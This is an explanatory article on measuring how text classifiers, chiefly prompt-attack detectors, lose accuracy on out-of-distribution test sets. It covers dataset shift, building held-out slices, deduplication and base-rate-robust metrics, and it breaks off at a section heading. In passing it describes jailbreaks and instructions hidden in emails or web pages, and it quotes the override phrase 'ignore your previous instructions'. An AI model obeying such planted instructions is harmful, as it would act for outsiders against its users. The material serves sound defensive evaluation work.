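# Out-of-distribution evaluation of text classifiers: measuring the performance gap across several held-out test sets

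## What is an out-of-distribution test set, and what is the gap?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories. Many classifiers answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email is spam, whether a comment is hate speech, or whether an essay was written by a person or a language model. Companies that build products on language models also use classifiers to detect prompt attacks, which are texts that try to make a language model break its rules or obey an outsider. Developers usually report a very good score on their own test texts, but the score usually falls on texts from other sources. An out-of-distribution test set is a collection of labelled texts that differs from the training texts in a known way, and the gap is how much lower the classifier scores on it than on the developers' own test texts.

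Nearly all these classifiers work in two steps. First, a function s gives a text x a score s(x), say between 0 and 1, which should be high for texts in the category in question (the "positive" texts, such as attacks) and low for all others (the "negative" or benign texts). The program then flags the text if s(x) is at least some threshold t. To train the classifier, a developer gathers correctly labeled texts, and an algorithm adjusts s until positives tend to score high and negatives low. The threshold is a separate choice. Lowering it catches more attacks but also flags more benign texts, without changing s.

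### Why a random split tests only familiar text

A flexible enough classifier can score well on its training texts by memorising them, so the developer holds back other labelled texts to evaluate it. Developers usually shuffle the whole collection and split it into a training part, a validation part for choices such as the threshold, and a test part that nobody uses until the end. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

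Shuffling the texts before splitting them gives each one an equal chance of landing in a given part, so the parts differ only randomly. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed (IID), so the held-back part is called the IID or in-distribution test set. A classifier's score on it is a fair estimate of its score on further texts from the same collections.

A score on a random test split estimates performance only on text from the same collections as the training data. Any quirk of those collections, such as a favourite topic or an odd way of formatting, appears in both the training and test parts. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) found an extreme case in two corpora of purchasing records, where about 61% of randomly chosen test rows repeated an item text already present in training, because organisations buy the same things again. The share stayed above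 54% under ten different definitions of "the same text". A grouped split, which keeps all repeats of a text in either training or test, reduced it to zero.

Deleting duplicates would not fix the problem, because two texts from the same collection can share its style or formatting without sharing a sentence. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, describes how this happens with prompt attacks. Developers pool many public datasets, many of which contain only attacks or only benign texts. In Fomin's pool of 17, six contained only attacks and five only benign texts. A classifier trained on such a pool can score well by learning that anything formatted like an email from the Enron corpus is harmless and anything formatted like the WildJailbreak dataset is malicious. The test texts have the same formatting, so the score stays close to perfect whether or not the classifier has learned anything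 about attacks.

A random split can still be a reasonable test. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of evaluation practice, warns that random splits can give optimistic estimates and represent real use poorly, but concludes that the right split depends on the purpose. If a classifier will only read submissions to one company's complaint form, a random split of past complaints is reasonable. A random split is less suitable for a prompt-attack filter, because its inputs come from unknown people and may differ from the examples collected to build it.

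### What a distribution is, and three ways it can change

Let X be a text and Y its correct label, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability that the next example will be a particular text with a particular label. Nobody can write this distribution down for real text, and we only ever have a sample from it. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) uses the term "dataset shift" whenever the training and test data follow different joint distributions. A test set is out-of-distribution when its joint distribution differs from that of the training data.

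The joint probability splits into two factors in two equivalent ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

P(X) is how common each text is, and P(Y | X) is the chance that a given text should be labeled positive. P(Y) is the share of positives, or base rate. P(X | Y) describes what the positives and the negatives each look like. The three standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

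| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the texts, P(X) | the right label for any given text | A classifier learns to spot favourable opinions in book reviews, then receives reviews of electronics |
| Label shift | the share of positives, P(Y) | what positives look like and what negatives look like | Half of the training prompts are attacks; in use, one prompt in a thousand is |
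| Concept shift | the right label for a given text | often the texts themselves | "It doesn't run" is a complaint about software and praise for a mascara |

Experimenters can create these shifts deliberately. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) used Amazon reviews, counting those with more than three stars as positive and those with fewer as negative. For covariate shift, they varied the mix of book and electronics reviews from entirely one category to entirely the other, and could keep the share of positives fixed. For label shift, they drew test samples with anywhere from 0% to 100% positives, without manipulating the product categories. They describe changing the cut-off for a positive review as one form of concept shift. For example, a three-star review is positive if the cut-off is 2.5 stars but negative if it is 3.5.

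The terminology is inconsistent. The mascara example comes from a survey of language-processing research, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), which uses it to illustrate "label shift", but the table calls this concept shift. What the table calls label shift is also known as "prior probability shift". Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected half a dozen rival names for dataset shift as a whole, along with definitions of covariate shift that contradict one another. A paper's formula is therefore a more reliable guide to which shift it means than the term it uses.

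Concept shift is hard to check in text because finding out whether the right label for a text has changed requires texts that occur in both sets. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) builds its method around this restriction, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual definition of concept shift breaks down when the training and test inputs do not overlap. Sets of prompts or comments normally have hardly any overlap, because a text of more than a few words almost never appears verbatim in a second source. In practice, somebody has to read both sets of labelling instructions and judge whether the same text would get the same label under both.

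The answer also depends on what input the classifier receives. According to the survey, the mascara problem disappears if the input includes the product type. For a prompt-attack detector, "forward this to everyone in my contacts" may be an ordinary request when the user types it and an attack when it appears in a web page that the language model is processing. A detector that receives only the text can't distinguish these cases, so it will misclassify one of them.

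Cai and colleagues assume that real shifts combine changes in the texts with changes in their correct labels. For text, this seems much closer to the truth than the view of Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who thought such combinations were rarer than the pure kinds of shift and too hard to solve. A second hate speech dataset usually has different topics, a different share of hateful posts, and different annotators with different instructions. The three names are best read as components of a shift, and most real test sets contain some of each.

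### Slices, gaps and the basic scores

A slice is a labelled test set that differs from the training data in a stated way, such as its source, its style or the type of attack it contains. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-attack detectors, has a typical layout. It pools three public datasets, splits the pool into training, validation and test parts, and adds three fixed test sets from other datasets. One of these three sets combines attacks from one outside dataset with benign prompts from another, chosen because they resemble attacks.

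Stating how a test set differs from the training data requires knowing what the training data contained, which can be hard to establish. RVL-CDIP is a widely used collection of scanned documents in categories such as "letter" and "budget". Some researchers tested classifiers trained on it with receipts, which they took to be outside its categories. The audit *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found that the "budget" category already contained receipts. The researchers could not have known this, because the collection's creators had never published definitions of the categories. The problem is harder for classifiers built on a pretrained language model, because that model was first trained on a very large body of unlabelled text that outsiders often cannot inspect. A test set that is new relative to the labelled training data may still contain text from the pretraining data.

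(The similar-sounding "OOD detection" is a different task: it asks whether an input came from a different distribution at all, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, define it, whereas the gap concerns whether the classifier still labels such inputs correctly.)

The gap on a slice is a subtraction:

gap = score on the in-distribution test set − score on the slice

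Both scores must come from the same classifier and the same metric. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) calls the gap the "source drop". It can be negative, because a slice can be easier than the home test set.

The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of positive texts that the classifier flags, P(s(X) ≥ t | Y = 1). The false-positive rate is the share of negative texts that it wrongly flags, P(s(X) ≥ t | Y = 0). Because a higher detection rate is better and a higher false-positive rate is worse, worse performance on a slice appears as a positive gap in the detection rate or a negative gap in the false-positive rate.

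The third metric, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three attacks (positives) score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two benign texts (negatives) score 0.5 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The prompt-attack detectors in the literature that Fomin criticises exceed an AUROC of 0.99 on random splits.

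The detection rate, the false-positive rate and AUROC depend on how the classifier scores positives and how it scores negatives, but not on the proportion of each, P(Y). González and colleagues point out that the first two therefore don't change under pure label shift. If a slice differs from the training data only in its share of attacks, its true gap is zero on all three metrics, though accuracy and precision do change with the base rate.

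The two rates should be reported separately because they can worsen independently, and a single combined score would hide which one had changed. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested several prompt-attack detectors on prompts from specialised fields. One detector, a small fine-tuned language model, caught only 43.5% of attacks in prompts about code but nearly all of them elsewhere. The detection rate of a simpler detector based on word frequencies did not fall on legal text, but it flagged 25.2% of the benign legal prompts.

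### An invented example

The figures below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. A developer trains a prompt-attack detector, picks a threshold on in-distribution validation texts, and uses that threshold for every test set. The in-distribution test set has 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign texts. Slice A comes from a new source, and slice B has a new style. Slice C contains only attacks, 120 of them, of a type absent from training. Slice D contains only benign texts, 300 of them, full of attack vocabulary, such as questions from people who study computer security.

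| Test set | Attacks caught | Detection rate | Gap (points) | Benign texts flagged | False-positive rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 950 of 1,000 | 95.0% | | 10 of 1,000 | 1.0% | |
| A: new source | 340 of 400 | 85.0% | 10.0 | 20 of 400 | 5.0% | −4.0 |
| B: new style | 180 of 200 | 90.0% | 5.0 | 4 of 200 | 2.0% | −1.0 |
| C: new attack type | 66 of 120 | 55.0% | 40.0 | none in the set | undefined | undefined |
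| D: attack vocabulary | none in the set | undefined | undefined | 45 of 300 | 15.0% | −14.0 |

On slice A, for example, 340 of 400 is 85.0%, 10.0 percentage points below 95.0%. These are raw gaps, and a different sample of 120 attacks for slice C would have given a figure somewhat different from 40.0. Slices C and D each contain only one kind of text, so each gives only one of the two rates and no AUROC.

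Real benchmarks also contain one-sided slices like these. Shire and Kim include a set of 405 disguised attacks, for which the false-positive rate is undefined, and a set of 1,472 benign prompts on security-related subjects, for which the detection rate is undefined. They fixed every threshold before testing on any of the shifted sets. One detector had an in-distribution score above 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of flagged texts that are attacks. It then flagged roughly a third of the benign prompts that came from outside public corpora. Shire and Kim built that set to provoke false alarms, and they caution that the figure does not estimate how often the detector would block ordinary users. The same caution applies to the 15.0% on slice D.

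## How are the held-out slices chosen and built?

Unlike the invented developer above, who already had four labelled slices, real developers have to build their own. They decide which differences to test, find or write texts that have those differences, label them consistently, and keep them away from the classifier until the final evaluation. Mistakes at this stage are serious because a confidence interval around the measured gap will not reveal them.

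### Start from the intended use

The first step is to write down what the classifier will read in use and how those texts may differ from the training texts. Suppose a company trains a prompt-attack detector on public collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to talk a language model out of its safety rules, and plans to run it on incoming customer email. The emails will be longer than the training prompts and in more languages. The attacks in the emails will be instructions hidden inside a message, whereas the training attacks are requests that a user typed. Each of these differences needs a slice. Attacks will also be much rarer in the email, but that difference doesn't need a slice because it alone changes neither the detection rate nor the false-positive rate.

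The second step is to build the in-distribution test set. Every gap is measured from the score on this set, so an inflated score inflates all the gaps. The developer should draw the set at random from each training source, in proportion to that source's share of the training data, and keep near-copies of a text on the same side of the split. It also helps to store each source's score separately, because a pooled score mostly reflects the largest sources. In Fomin's pool, for example, the datasets ranged from 400 to 15,000 prompts.

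### Decide what each slice changes

A slice is easiest to interpret when it changes only one thing, and the surest way to build such a slice is to alter texts from the in-distribution test set. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* with a test set of jailbreaks and benign prompts. Their program replaced letters with look-alike digits and symbols, added typing errors and inserted invisible characters. Each altered prompt has the same topic, source and label as its original in the reference set, so only the alterations can explain a drop in performance.

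Texts from a new source nearly always differ from the training data in several ways at once. The audit *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* describes a slice of 1,002 documents for testing classifiers trained on RVL-CDIP, a collection of old paper documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies. The new documents are mostly recent, mostly created on a computer, and about other subjects. If a classifier does badly on them, nobody can tell from the score alone whether age, medium or subject was responsible. But such combinations will also occur in real use, so a good test suite needs some slices that change several factors as well as slices that change only one.

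A dataset with a different name may still come from the same source. The audit surveyed 34 papers that report results on RVL-CDIP and found that 29 tested document classification only on data from one litigation archive. Several of these also used Tobacco3482, which comes from the same archive. Fomin merged two datasets of password-stealing prompts because they used the same system prompt (the standing instructions a language model receives before the user's text).

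When no outside dataset is available, a developer can split the existing collection in a non-random way:

- **By time.** The developer trains on texts written before some date and tests on later ones. This imitates real use well, but it mixes new topics, new attack types and changes in the share of attacks. The date must be when somebody wrote the text, which may be years before it entered a dataset.
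- **By cluster.** A program converts each text to an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and groups nearby texts. The developer then holds out whole groups. Somebody still has to read samples from the held-out groups, because an algorithm's cluster may not match any difference that a person could name.
- **By likelihood.** A language model assigns each text a probability, and the developer holds out the least probable texts. Long texts always have low total probability, so the program should divide the log-probability by the number of words or word pieces. Even then, the improbable end will contain garbled text as well as unusual attacks.

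In all three kinds of split, the training and test data share the collection's formatting and labelling habits, so the performance drop will often be smaller than it would be on data from a new source.

### GLUE-X and BOSS: popularity against difficulty

Two public benchmarks show how much the choice of slices matters. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built the older one, *GLUE-X*, from GLUE, a standard set of English language-understanding tasks. They kept the training data for eight GLUE tasks and added 13 test datasets from other sources. Their stated criteria were that the datasets be popular, come from different domains and have the same labels as the original task. For judging whether a review is favourable, they trained classifiers on sentences from film reviews and tested them on reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and the Indian shop Flipkart. To get a human score to compare with the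 classifiers', they also had people label 1,000 texts from each test dataset after seeing a few examples from the training dataset.

Popularity is a weak criterion, since IMDb also consists of film reviews. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, complained that earlier benchmarks contained test sets that were too similar to the training data or too easy. Their own benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks, each with one training dataset and three outside test datasets. They chose the datasets by three rules:

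1. The training dataset should be large and varied, so that a classifier has a fair chance to learn the task.
2. The test datasets should come from different text sources, at most one from each, and have low similarity in meaning to the others.
3. Among the remaining candidates, those that cause the largest drop in performance take priority.

To measure similarity, Yuan and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all texts in a dataset and compared the averages, on a scale where 100 means identical. To measure the drop, they trained one classifier, a version of Google's T5 language model, on the training dataset and tested it on every candidate. For sentiment, they trained it on Amazon reviews. It scored 90.94% on Amazon's own test set and had these results elsewhere:

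| Candidate | Texts | Classes | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy (%) | Chosen for BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSC | product reviews | 2 | 86.02 | 95.63 | no |
| IMDb | film reviews | 2 | 36.67 | 92.69 | no |
| Yelp | business reviews | 3 | 49.22 | 89.25 | no |
| SST | film reviews | 3 | 33.70 | 75.16 | yes |
| SemEval | tweets | 3 | 24.74 | 49.90 | yes |
| DynaSent | sentences chosen or written to fool classifiers | 3 | 57.30 | 47.38 | yes |

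The similarity score predicts the drop poorly. DynaSent is closer to Amazon than Yelp is, yet accuracy is 42 points lower on DynaSent than on Yelp. This is a reason to measure the drop directly, as the third rule requires, but selecting datasets by their drop inflates the average gap. Across all six candidates, average accuracy is 75.0% and the average gap is 15.9 points. Across the three chosen ones, average accuracy is 57.5% and the average gap is 33.5 points.

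Part of that difference arises because DSC and IMDb have no neutral reviews, which makes them easier. Without them, the average gap of the candidates is 25.5 points. The third rule mattered only in choosing between SST and IMDb for film reviews, since DynaSent and SemEval were each the only candidate of their kind. Choosing IMDb would have given an average gap of 27.6 points, so choosing SST added almost six points.

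Choosing hard test sets is reasonable for a benchmark that new classifiers should not solve within a year. It is a bad way to estimate how much performance a classifier will lose on new text, because it selects slices by the same quantity the developer wants to measure. It also ties the benchmark to the classifier used for selection, since a different one may have less trouble with the texts on which T5 failed. A developer who wants an unbiased average should choose the slices before scoring anything and report the easy ones too.

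### Give every dataset one label definition

Public datasets have different labelling instructions, so before combining them, the developer needs a written definition of the positive class and a rule that converts each dataset's labels to it. Some conversions are simple. For BOSS, Yuan and colleagues converted star ratings from one to five into three classes by keeping only reviews with one, three or five stars. They also discarded surplus texts so that all classes in a dataset were equally common, which removes most label shift.

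Other label conversions hide a difference between the datasets' definitions. For toxicity, BOSS trains on Civil Comments, where a comment is toxic if its toxicity score is at least 0.5, and tests on Implicit Hate, where the positive tweets are those that annotators considered hateful. A crude personal insult can be toxic under the first definition and "not hate" under the second. A classifier that follows its training labels and flags the insult is then marked wrong, and the error widens the measured gap as if the classifier had failed to generalise. Evaluators can check for this problem by relabelling a few hundred texts from each dataset under a single definition and counting how many labels change.

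In extreme cases, the classifier's definition of the target class barely overlaps with the test set's. Majhi and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a content filter from Meta, on their jailbreaks, and its F1 was zero on every test set. The filter covers 14 kinds of harmful content, and a prompt such as "ignore your previous instructions" belongs to none of them. They rightly call this a mismatch of categories rather than a failure of the model.

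Discarding ambiguous texts improves label agreement, but the same rule must apply to the in-distribution test set. The 1,002-document slice includes only clear examples of each category, whereas the original RVL-CDIP test set had no such filter and contains many wrong or debatable labels. The slice is easier in that respect, so the measured performance gap is probably too small.

### Remove near-duplicates within and across sources

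A grouped split keeps known repeats together, but somebody has to find them first. The usual quick method is to compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of each text and look for matches. Majhi and colleagues used hashes to confirm that no text appeared in both training and test data. But changing a single character changes the hash completely, so this method misses a jailbreak template reused with a different harmful request in the middle.

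The RVL-CDIP audit used a slower method that also suits plain text. A program computed an embedding of each document and retrieved the ten most similar training documents for every test document. A second program then compared the recognised text and visual features of each pair in detail. The researchers set the cut-offs using 1,472 hand-judged pairs. With those settings, every pair that the program called a duplicate was one, and it found 82.9% of the true duplicates. It reported a near-copy in training for 35.2% of the test documents, and the real share is probably higher because the program missed some duplicates. The validation set had almost the same rate. Re-splitting the collection would not help because the copies are spread throughout it, so they have to be deleted.

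What counts as a duplicate depends on the task. The audit counted two copies of a form with different entries as duplicates, because a form's layout largely determines its category. Two jailbreaks built from the same template are likewise duplicates if the detector could learn the template.

Copies also occur between datasets. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts in the pool had an exact copy in another dataset, and all of these were benign. Holding out a whole dataset doesn't remove this leak, although Fomin says it does. If a prompt occurs in datasets A and B, holding out A leaves the copy in B among the training texts, so the classifier looks better on the benign prompts in A than it should. The developer therefore has to remove duplicates before holding out any dataset. If the classifier is already trained, the developer can only delete the copies from the held-out slice.

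### Check whether a second classifier can name the dataset

After cleaning, it is worth testing how easily a program can tell the datasets apart. To do this, the developer trains a second classifier on the same inputs to predict which dataset each one came from. When Fomin did this with features computed inside a language model, the second classifier was right for 96.6% of prompts, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset.

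Such a result means that a classifier can use a text's source as a shortcut to its label, especially when many datasets in the pool are one-sided, as in Fomin's. It does not prove that the attack detector uses this shortcut. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, AUROC changed by only 0.1 points because other features compensated. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

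The RVL-CDIP audit ran a similar check and took it further. Lawyers had stamped an identification code on most of the pages. A classifier given only information about these codes, such as their position and digits, assigned 69.2% of documents to the correct one of 16 categories, compared with about 6% for guessing. When the researchers then erased the codes, a leading document classifier lost 11.0 points of accuracy, which showed that it had relied on them.

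The dataset-naming check is more useful when the developer runs it separately on benign texts and on attacks, so that the second classifier can't narrow down the dataset by recognising attacks. The developer can also train the second classifier to separate a proposed slice from the training texts. If it does no better than chance, the slice may not be out-of-distribution in any way that matters. If it succeeds easily, somebody should check which features it uses, because it could be relying on a stray header rather than the difference the slice is meant to test.

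### Give each attack slice its own benign texts

Public attack datasets are easy to find, so held-out slices tend to consist mostly of attacks. Majhi and colleagues built their out-of-distribution test set from five sources kept out of training. It contained 3,196 attacks and only 100 benign prompts. Their main metric was F1. A program that flags everything would get an F1 of 0.985 on this set, because it catches all the attacks and 97% of the texts it flags are attacks.

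No detector in Majhi and colleagues' main comparison beat that figure. Meta's PromptGuard scored 0.984 and flagged all 100 benign prompts. Mamba, a small fine-tuned language model, scored 0.981 and flagged 42 of them. A simpler detector based on word frequencies scored 0.424 because it missed most of the attacks, but it flagged only seven benign prompts. Majhi and colleagues point out the problem with F1 themselves. Reporting the two rates separately would help, but the false-positive rate would still rest on 100 prompts from a single source, while the attacks come from five.

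Benign texts should match the attacks in source, format, length and language, so that only the attack separates the two groups. In Fomin's tests, one detector was a general-purpose language model instructed to act as a security analyst. It caught 93% of the attacks hidden in outside data such as emails and flagged 18.9% of benign texts overall. But it flagged 91.1% of the benign emails from BIPIA, a dataset that also supplied many of the attacks. Without those emails, the test would not have shown that the detector flagged almost any email of that kind.

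BIPIA inserts a malicious instruction into an ordinary email, table or piece of code, so the untouched original can serve as the matching benign text with little extra work. A slice also needs benign texts that resemble attacks in content, such as the security-related prompts in Shire and Kim's benchmark. The developer should report the false-positive rate on these texts separately, because their share of the slice is arbitrary and would affect a pooled rate.

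### Keep the slices out of every decision

A slice kept out of the training data still influences the classifier if a developer tries several settings and keeps the one that scores best on that slice. Suppose 20 settings all have a true detection rate of 70% on a slice with 100 attacks. Chance alone gives each measured rate a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points. If the settings' errors were independent, the best of the 20 measured rates would on average be between 78% and 79%. The real inflation is smaller because all the settings are tested on the same texts. Some settings may also suit this slice and no other, in which case the score is accurate for the slice but a poor guide to performance on new text.

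This matters most when researchers compare methods, since careful tuning can improve results as much as a new method does. *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization* (Hwang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) cites an image-classification study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), which found that carefully implemented ordinary training was competitive with the best algorithms designed for new domains. Hwang and colleagues think the finding partly reflects averaging over domains, which can hide large differences in worst-case performance. Either way, an advantage that appears only after tuning on the held-out domain is not evidence that a method generalises. The restriction on tuning with held-out data also applies to setting thresholds and deciding when to stop training.

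Majhi and colleagues saved 18 versions of Mamba during training and picked one by its average score on seven test sets, including the out-of-distribution set. To check how much harm this had done, they later repeated the choice using only validation data. The version picked this way had an F1 within 0.019 of the best available on every task they rechecked, and within 0.0002 on the out-of-distribution set. The harm was slight here, but successive versions from one training run are much alike, and choosing among different models or training sets by test score could do more harm.

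Training on the held-out sources has a much larger effect. Majhi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, on four sources and tested it on the other five, where its F1 was 0.795. When they fine-tuned it on a random 70% of all nine sources pooled, F1 on the same five-source test set rose to 0.997. Unless the researchers removed them, roughly 70% of the test texts were also in the second training set. The higher figure is effectively an in-distribution score, and the label "out-of-distribution test set" would mislead a reader who saw nothing else. The Mamba score of 0.981 is also doubtful as an out-of-distribution result, because one version of that model produced the scores on all the test sets and the description of its training does not make clear which jailbreak sources it included.

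### What pretraining does to the word "unseen"

A slice that is absent from the labelled training data may still occur in the pretraining text, especially if it comes from a public dataset on the web. In 22 of the 34 papers in the RVL-CDIP survey, the models were pretrained on the archive that the test documents came from, or on data derived from it.

Pretraining on a slice's unlabelled text does less harm than training on its labels, but the model can still learn the slice's vocabulary and style, which it cannot do for future attacks. If the web copy of a dataset includes its labels, the pretraining data may contain those too. Both effects make the measured gap smaller than it would be on new text. They can also distort comparisons between classifiers built on different language models, because the slice may be in one model's pretraining data and not the other's.

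The best way to keep a held-out slice separate from the language model's training data is to use texts written after that data ends, or texts that have never been public. If neither is available, the developer should make a narrower claim, such as "absent from the labelled fine-tuning data; presence in pretraining unknown". The same wording suits ready-made detectors whose makers have not published a full list of training data. Deduplication cannot rule out overlap with undisclosed data because it requires access to both sets of texts.

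### Leave-one-dataset-out and leave-one-category-out

With only a handful of public datasets, giving some up as permanent slices is expensive. Leave-one-dataset-out uses each dataset for both purposes in turn:

1. Remove near-duplicates across the whole pool and merge datasets with a common origin, leaving K datasets, D₁ to D_K.
2. For each dataset Dᵢ, train a classifier fᵢ on all the others. Choose its settings and threshold without looking at Dᵢ.
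3. Measure fᵢ on Dᵢ, and on in-distribution test texts from the datasets it was trained on.
4. Subtract the first score from the second to get the gap for Dᵢ.

For each dataset Dᵢ, Fomin compares fᵢ with a classifier trained on part of Dᵢ, testing both on texts from Dᵢ. The difference in their scores shows how much a classifier gains from having seen the dataset, which is not the same as the gap. One-sided datasets are awkward under either method because each yields only one of the two rates.

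The procedure requires K trainings. Each took minutes for Fomin's simple classifiers, but fine-tuning a large model 17 times may take too much compute. To choose among S settings by how well they generalise to new datasets, without using the held-out dataset, the developer must run a second leave-one-dataset-out loop inside each fold. This takes K × (K − 1) × S trainings plus K final ones. With 17 datasets and 10 settings, that makes 2,737 trainings.

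Leave-one-category-out holds out all datasets of one kind of text at once, such as direct requests for harmful content or instructions hidden in emails, and repeats this for each kind. It needs fewer training runs than holding out one dataset at a time, because there are fewer categories than datasets, and it is usually a harder test. Fomin's pool had two datasets of direct harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. When Fomin held out one at a time, the classifier could still learn what such requests look like from the other. Average accuracy on the two datasets was 71.1% in that setup and 44.6% when both were held out. Accuracy on jailbreaks hardly changed, but that test was probably incomplete, because Fomin held out the two datasets devoted to jailbreaks while several mixed datasets in the pool also contain some. Removing an attack type completely requires a type label on every text, not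 just on every dataset.

| | Leave-one-dataset-out | Leave-one-category-out | Fixed slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| What training lacks | one dataset at a time | every dataset of one kind at a time | the same slices throughout |
| Trainings, without tuning | one per dataset | one per category | one |
| What the scores describe | a training method, on new sources | a training method, on new kinds of text | one finished classifier |

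Neither loop tests the classifier that people will use. As Hwang and colleagues point out, leaving out each of N datasets in turn produces N models, and the developer then trains another on all the datasets. That final model is trained on more data than any of the N, so it may do better on new text, but no dataset is left to test it on. The loops are therefore most useful for choosing a training method and finding which sources are hard to predict from the rest. A developer who can spare the data should set aside a few fixed slices before starting the loop and score the final classifier on them once.

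## Which score should be compared, and at what threshold?

After building the slices, the developer has to choose a metric. A poor choice can show a gap when the classifier is working exactly as before, or hide one when it is failing. The most familiar metrics, accuracy, precision and F1, are also the riskiest here because they depend on the proportion of positives in the test set. Accuracy is the share of all texts that the classifier labels correctly. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are positive, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate.

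### Accuracy, precision and F1 change with the base rate

On slice A of the invented example, the detector catches 85% of attacks and flags 5% of benign texts. The slice has 400 of each, so the detector flags 340 attacks and 20 benign texts, and its precision is 340/360, or 94%. If the developer had collected 3,600 benign texts of the same kind instead of 400, the detector would flag 180 of them, and precision would fall to 340/520, or 65%.

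| Share of attacks in the slice | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy of a program that flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.4% | 0.895 | 90.0% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 65.4% | 0.739 | 94.0% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 14.7% | 0.250 | 94.9% | 99.0% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows, yet precision collapses while accuracy rises. If π is the share of attacks, then

precision = π · detection rate / (π · detection rate + (1 − π) · false-positive rate)

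so a difference in precision between two slices may come from π alone. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, show this problem in a fraud detection system. Its score on a precision-based metric fell over time, but so did the share of fraudulent transactions, and the metric could not show whether the system had become worse at recognising fraud. Test sets also tend to flatter precision. As *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) points out, researchers often keep every example of a rare class and discard most of the common one, which leaves far fewer false positives than there would be in use.

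The simplest solution is to report the detection rate and the false-positive rate instead, always together. Thorat and Caines (2025), in *DACTYL*, trained detectors of AI-written text with two different training objectives and tested them on student essays from outside the training collections. At the lowest false-positive rate each could reach, the best conventionally trained detector caught 85.7% of the AI-written essays and wrongly flagged 91.4% of the human ones, while the detector trained with the other objective caught 84.2% and wrongly flagged only 0.7%. The conventionally trained detector had been slightly better on essays from the training collections.

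If the developer needs a single figure, they can recalculate every slice's precision at the same stated base rate, π₀. Siblini and colleagues do this by multiplying false positives by π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π)), where π is the slice's own base rate. For slice A and a stated base rate of 10%, the multiplier is 9, which turns 20 false positives into 180 and gives the 65% precision above. The developer can then use the recalculated precision to calculate F1, as in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a study of methods for steering language models.

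The stated base rate should be close to the one expected in use. On four datasets with very few positives, Siblini and colleagues found that a reference rate of 50% made their metrics rank models more like AUROC than like the original precision-based metrics. Reweighting can't make up for a small sample. At a base rate of one attack in a thousand, each of the 20 false positives on slice A would count 999 times, so a few more or fewer false positives would change the result considerably.

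### Slices with only attacks or only benign texts

Accuracy is even more misleading on one-sided slices. On slice C, which contains only attacks, accuracy is the detection rate, 55%. On slice D, which contains only benign texts, it is one minus the false-positive rate, 85%. The 30-point difference doesn't mean the detector works better on D, because the two figures measure different errors. A program that flags everything would be 100% accurate on C and 0% accurate on D. For the same reason, average accuracy over many one-sided slices depends mostly on how many of them contain only attacks. Precision is also misleading, because on slice C it is 100% for any detector that flags at least one text.

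A slice of test data that contains only one class also has no AUROC of its own. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), a study of tissue images, excludes such groups of cases. The alternative is to take examples of the missing class from another test set.

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, developed such comparisons for classifiers of toxic comments. They wanted to know whether a classifier treats comments that mention a particular group, such as gay people, differently from other comments. For each group they calculate three AUROCs:

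- toxic comments that mention the group against harmless comments that mention it
- toxic comments from the rest of the data against harmless comments that mention the group
- toxic comments that mention the group against harmless comments from the rest of the data

They tested an early version of a public toxicity classifier on simple generated sentences. For sentences containing the word "homosexual", the three values were 0.98, 0.43 and 1.00. The classifier could therefore tell toxic from harmless sentences when both contained the word. But it usually scored harmless sentences with the word higher than toxic sentences without it. A threshold low enough to catch most toxic sentences would therefore flag many harmless ones that mention gay people.

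The same method gives slice C an AUROC, but the value depends on which benign texts are borrowed. Suppose three of its attacks score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Against three ordinary benign texts that score 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the AUROC is 1. Against three benign texts from slice D that score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, the attack scores higher in only five of nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.56. To measure a gap, the developer should use the same benign texts for the slice C attacks and the in-distribution attacks, so that any difference in AUROC comes from the attacks.

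### AUROC within each slice and over pooled slices

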